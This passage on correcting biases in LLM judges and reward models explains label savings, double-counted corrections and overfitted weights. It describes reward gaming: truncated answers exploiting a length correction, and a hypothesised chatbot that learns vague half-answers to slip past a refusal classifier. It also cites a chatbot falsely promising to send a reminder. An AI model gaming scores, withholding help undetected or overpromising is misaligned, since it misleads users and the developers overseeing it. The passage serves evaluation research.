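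If judge verdicts are plentiful and λ has its best value, the number of human labels needed for a given precision falls by a fraction ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and people's. A correlation of 0.5 reduces the number by 25%, so 300 labels with the judge give the same precision as 400 without it. Halving the number requires a correlation of about 0.71.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2025) proved a more general limit in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier*. If the judge is no more accurate than the model it is evaluating, no method of this kind can save more than half the labels. This limit matters because developers often want to evaluate a new model that is better than any available judge.

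The estimate is also reliable only if the sample is representative. If refusals are rare, 400 random comparisons may contain ten of them, which is enough for estimating an overall win rate but far too few for estimating the win rate of refusals. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) takes a related approach that accounts for how often a judge passes good answers and how often it wrongly passes bad ones. One version lets a judge's reliability vary between kinds of output, which would suit a judge that is accurate on ordinary answers and lenient on refusals. But an average can't serve as a training signal, because training needs a score for each answer.

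### How corrections fail

When two qualities often occur together, correcting for each separately can correct the same bias twice. Suppose a judge overrates refusals by 1 in log-odds and has no preference about length. Refusals are usually short, so a developer who looks only at length might find that the judge overrates short answers by 0.3. Applying both corrections would take 1.3 off a short refusal and 0.3 off a short, helpful answer that needed no correction. Fitting the two axes together avoids this only if the labeled pairs include enough long refusals and short helpful answers to tell the effects apart. Merging related qualities, as Maia Polo and colleagues did, gives steadier estimates, but then a developer can't tell which quality in the group matters.

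A correction can also go too far. The weights that Cao and colleagues fitted to RM-Bench passed their held-out test because the held-out pairs also set a plain correct answer against an elaborate wrong one. The same weights might pick the wrong answer most of the time if the styles were reversed. A good test set therefore includes both long answers that people liked and long answers that they didn't. The test should also measure agreement with people on individual pairs, since retraining reward models on altered pairs made them choose long answers less often without clearly improving their agreement with people about length.

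A model trained against a corrected score can learn to exploit the correction. Dubois and colleagues showed how a length correction could be exploited by cutting most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The altered set won 3.7% of comparisons. A plain version of the length correction attributed the losses to the answers' shortness and raised the win rate to 25.9%. Limiting the size of the length weight reduced it to 12.2%, still more than three times the uncorrected figure.

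A chatbot could learn to get around the correction for refusals without anyone intending it. If a classifier detects refusals and each one lowers the score by 1.42, training will favor replies that withhold the answer in ways the classifier misses, such as vague half-answers. Detected refusals would fall, so the correction would look successful, but users would get no more help than before. To notice this, the developer needs human labels on the newly trained model's answers, because the old labels describe answers the model no longer writes.

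Finally, a correction can make an evaluator agree with people who are wrong. In one of Cao and colleagues' cases, taken from RewardBench, a user asked a chatbot for a reminder in 30 minutes to pick up milk. One reply explained that the model has no sense of time and offered instructions for setting an alarm. The other cheerfully promised to send the reminder. RewardBench marks the first reply as better, but four of the seven human raters preferred the second. If the chatbot has no way to send reminders, the promise is false and the user won't get one. A correction fitted to many verdicts like these would make the judge give less weight to admitting limitations, and testing it on held-out labels from the same raters would show an improvement.
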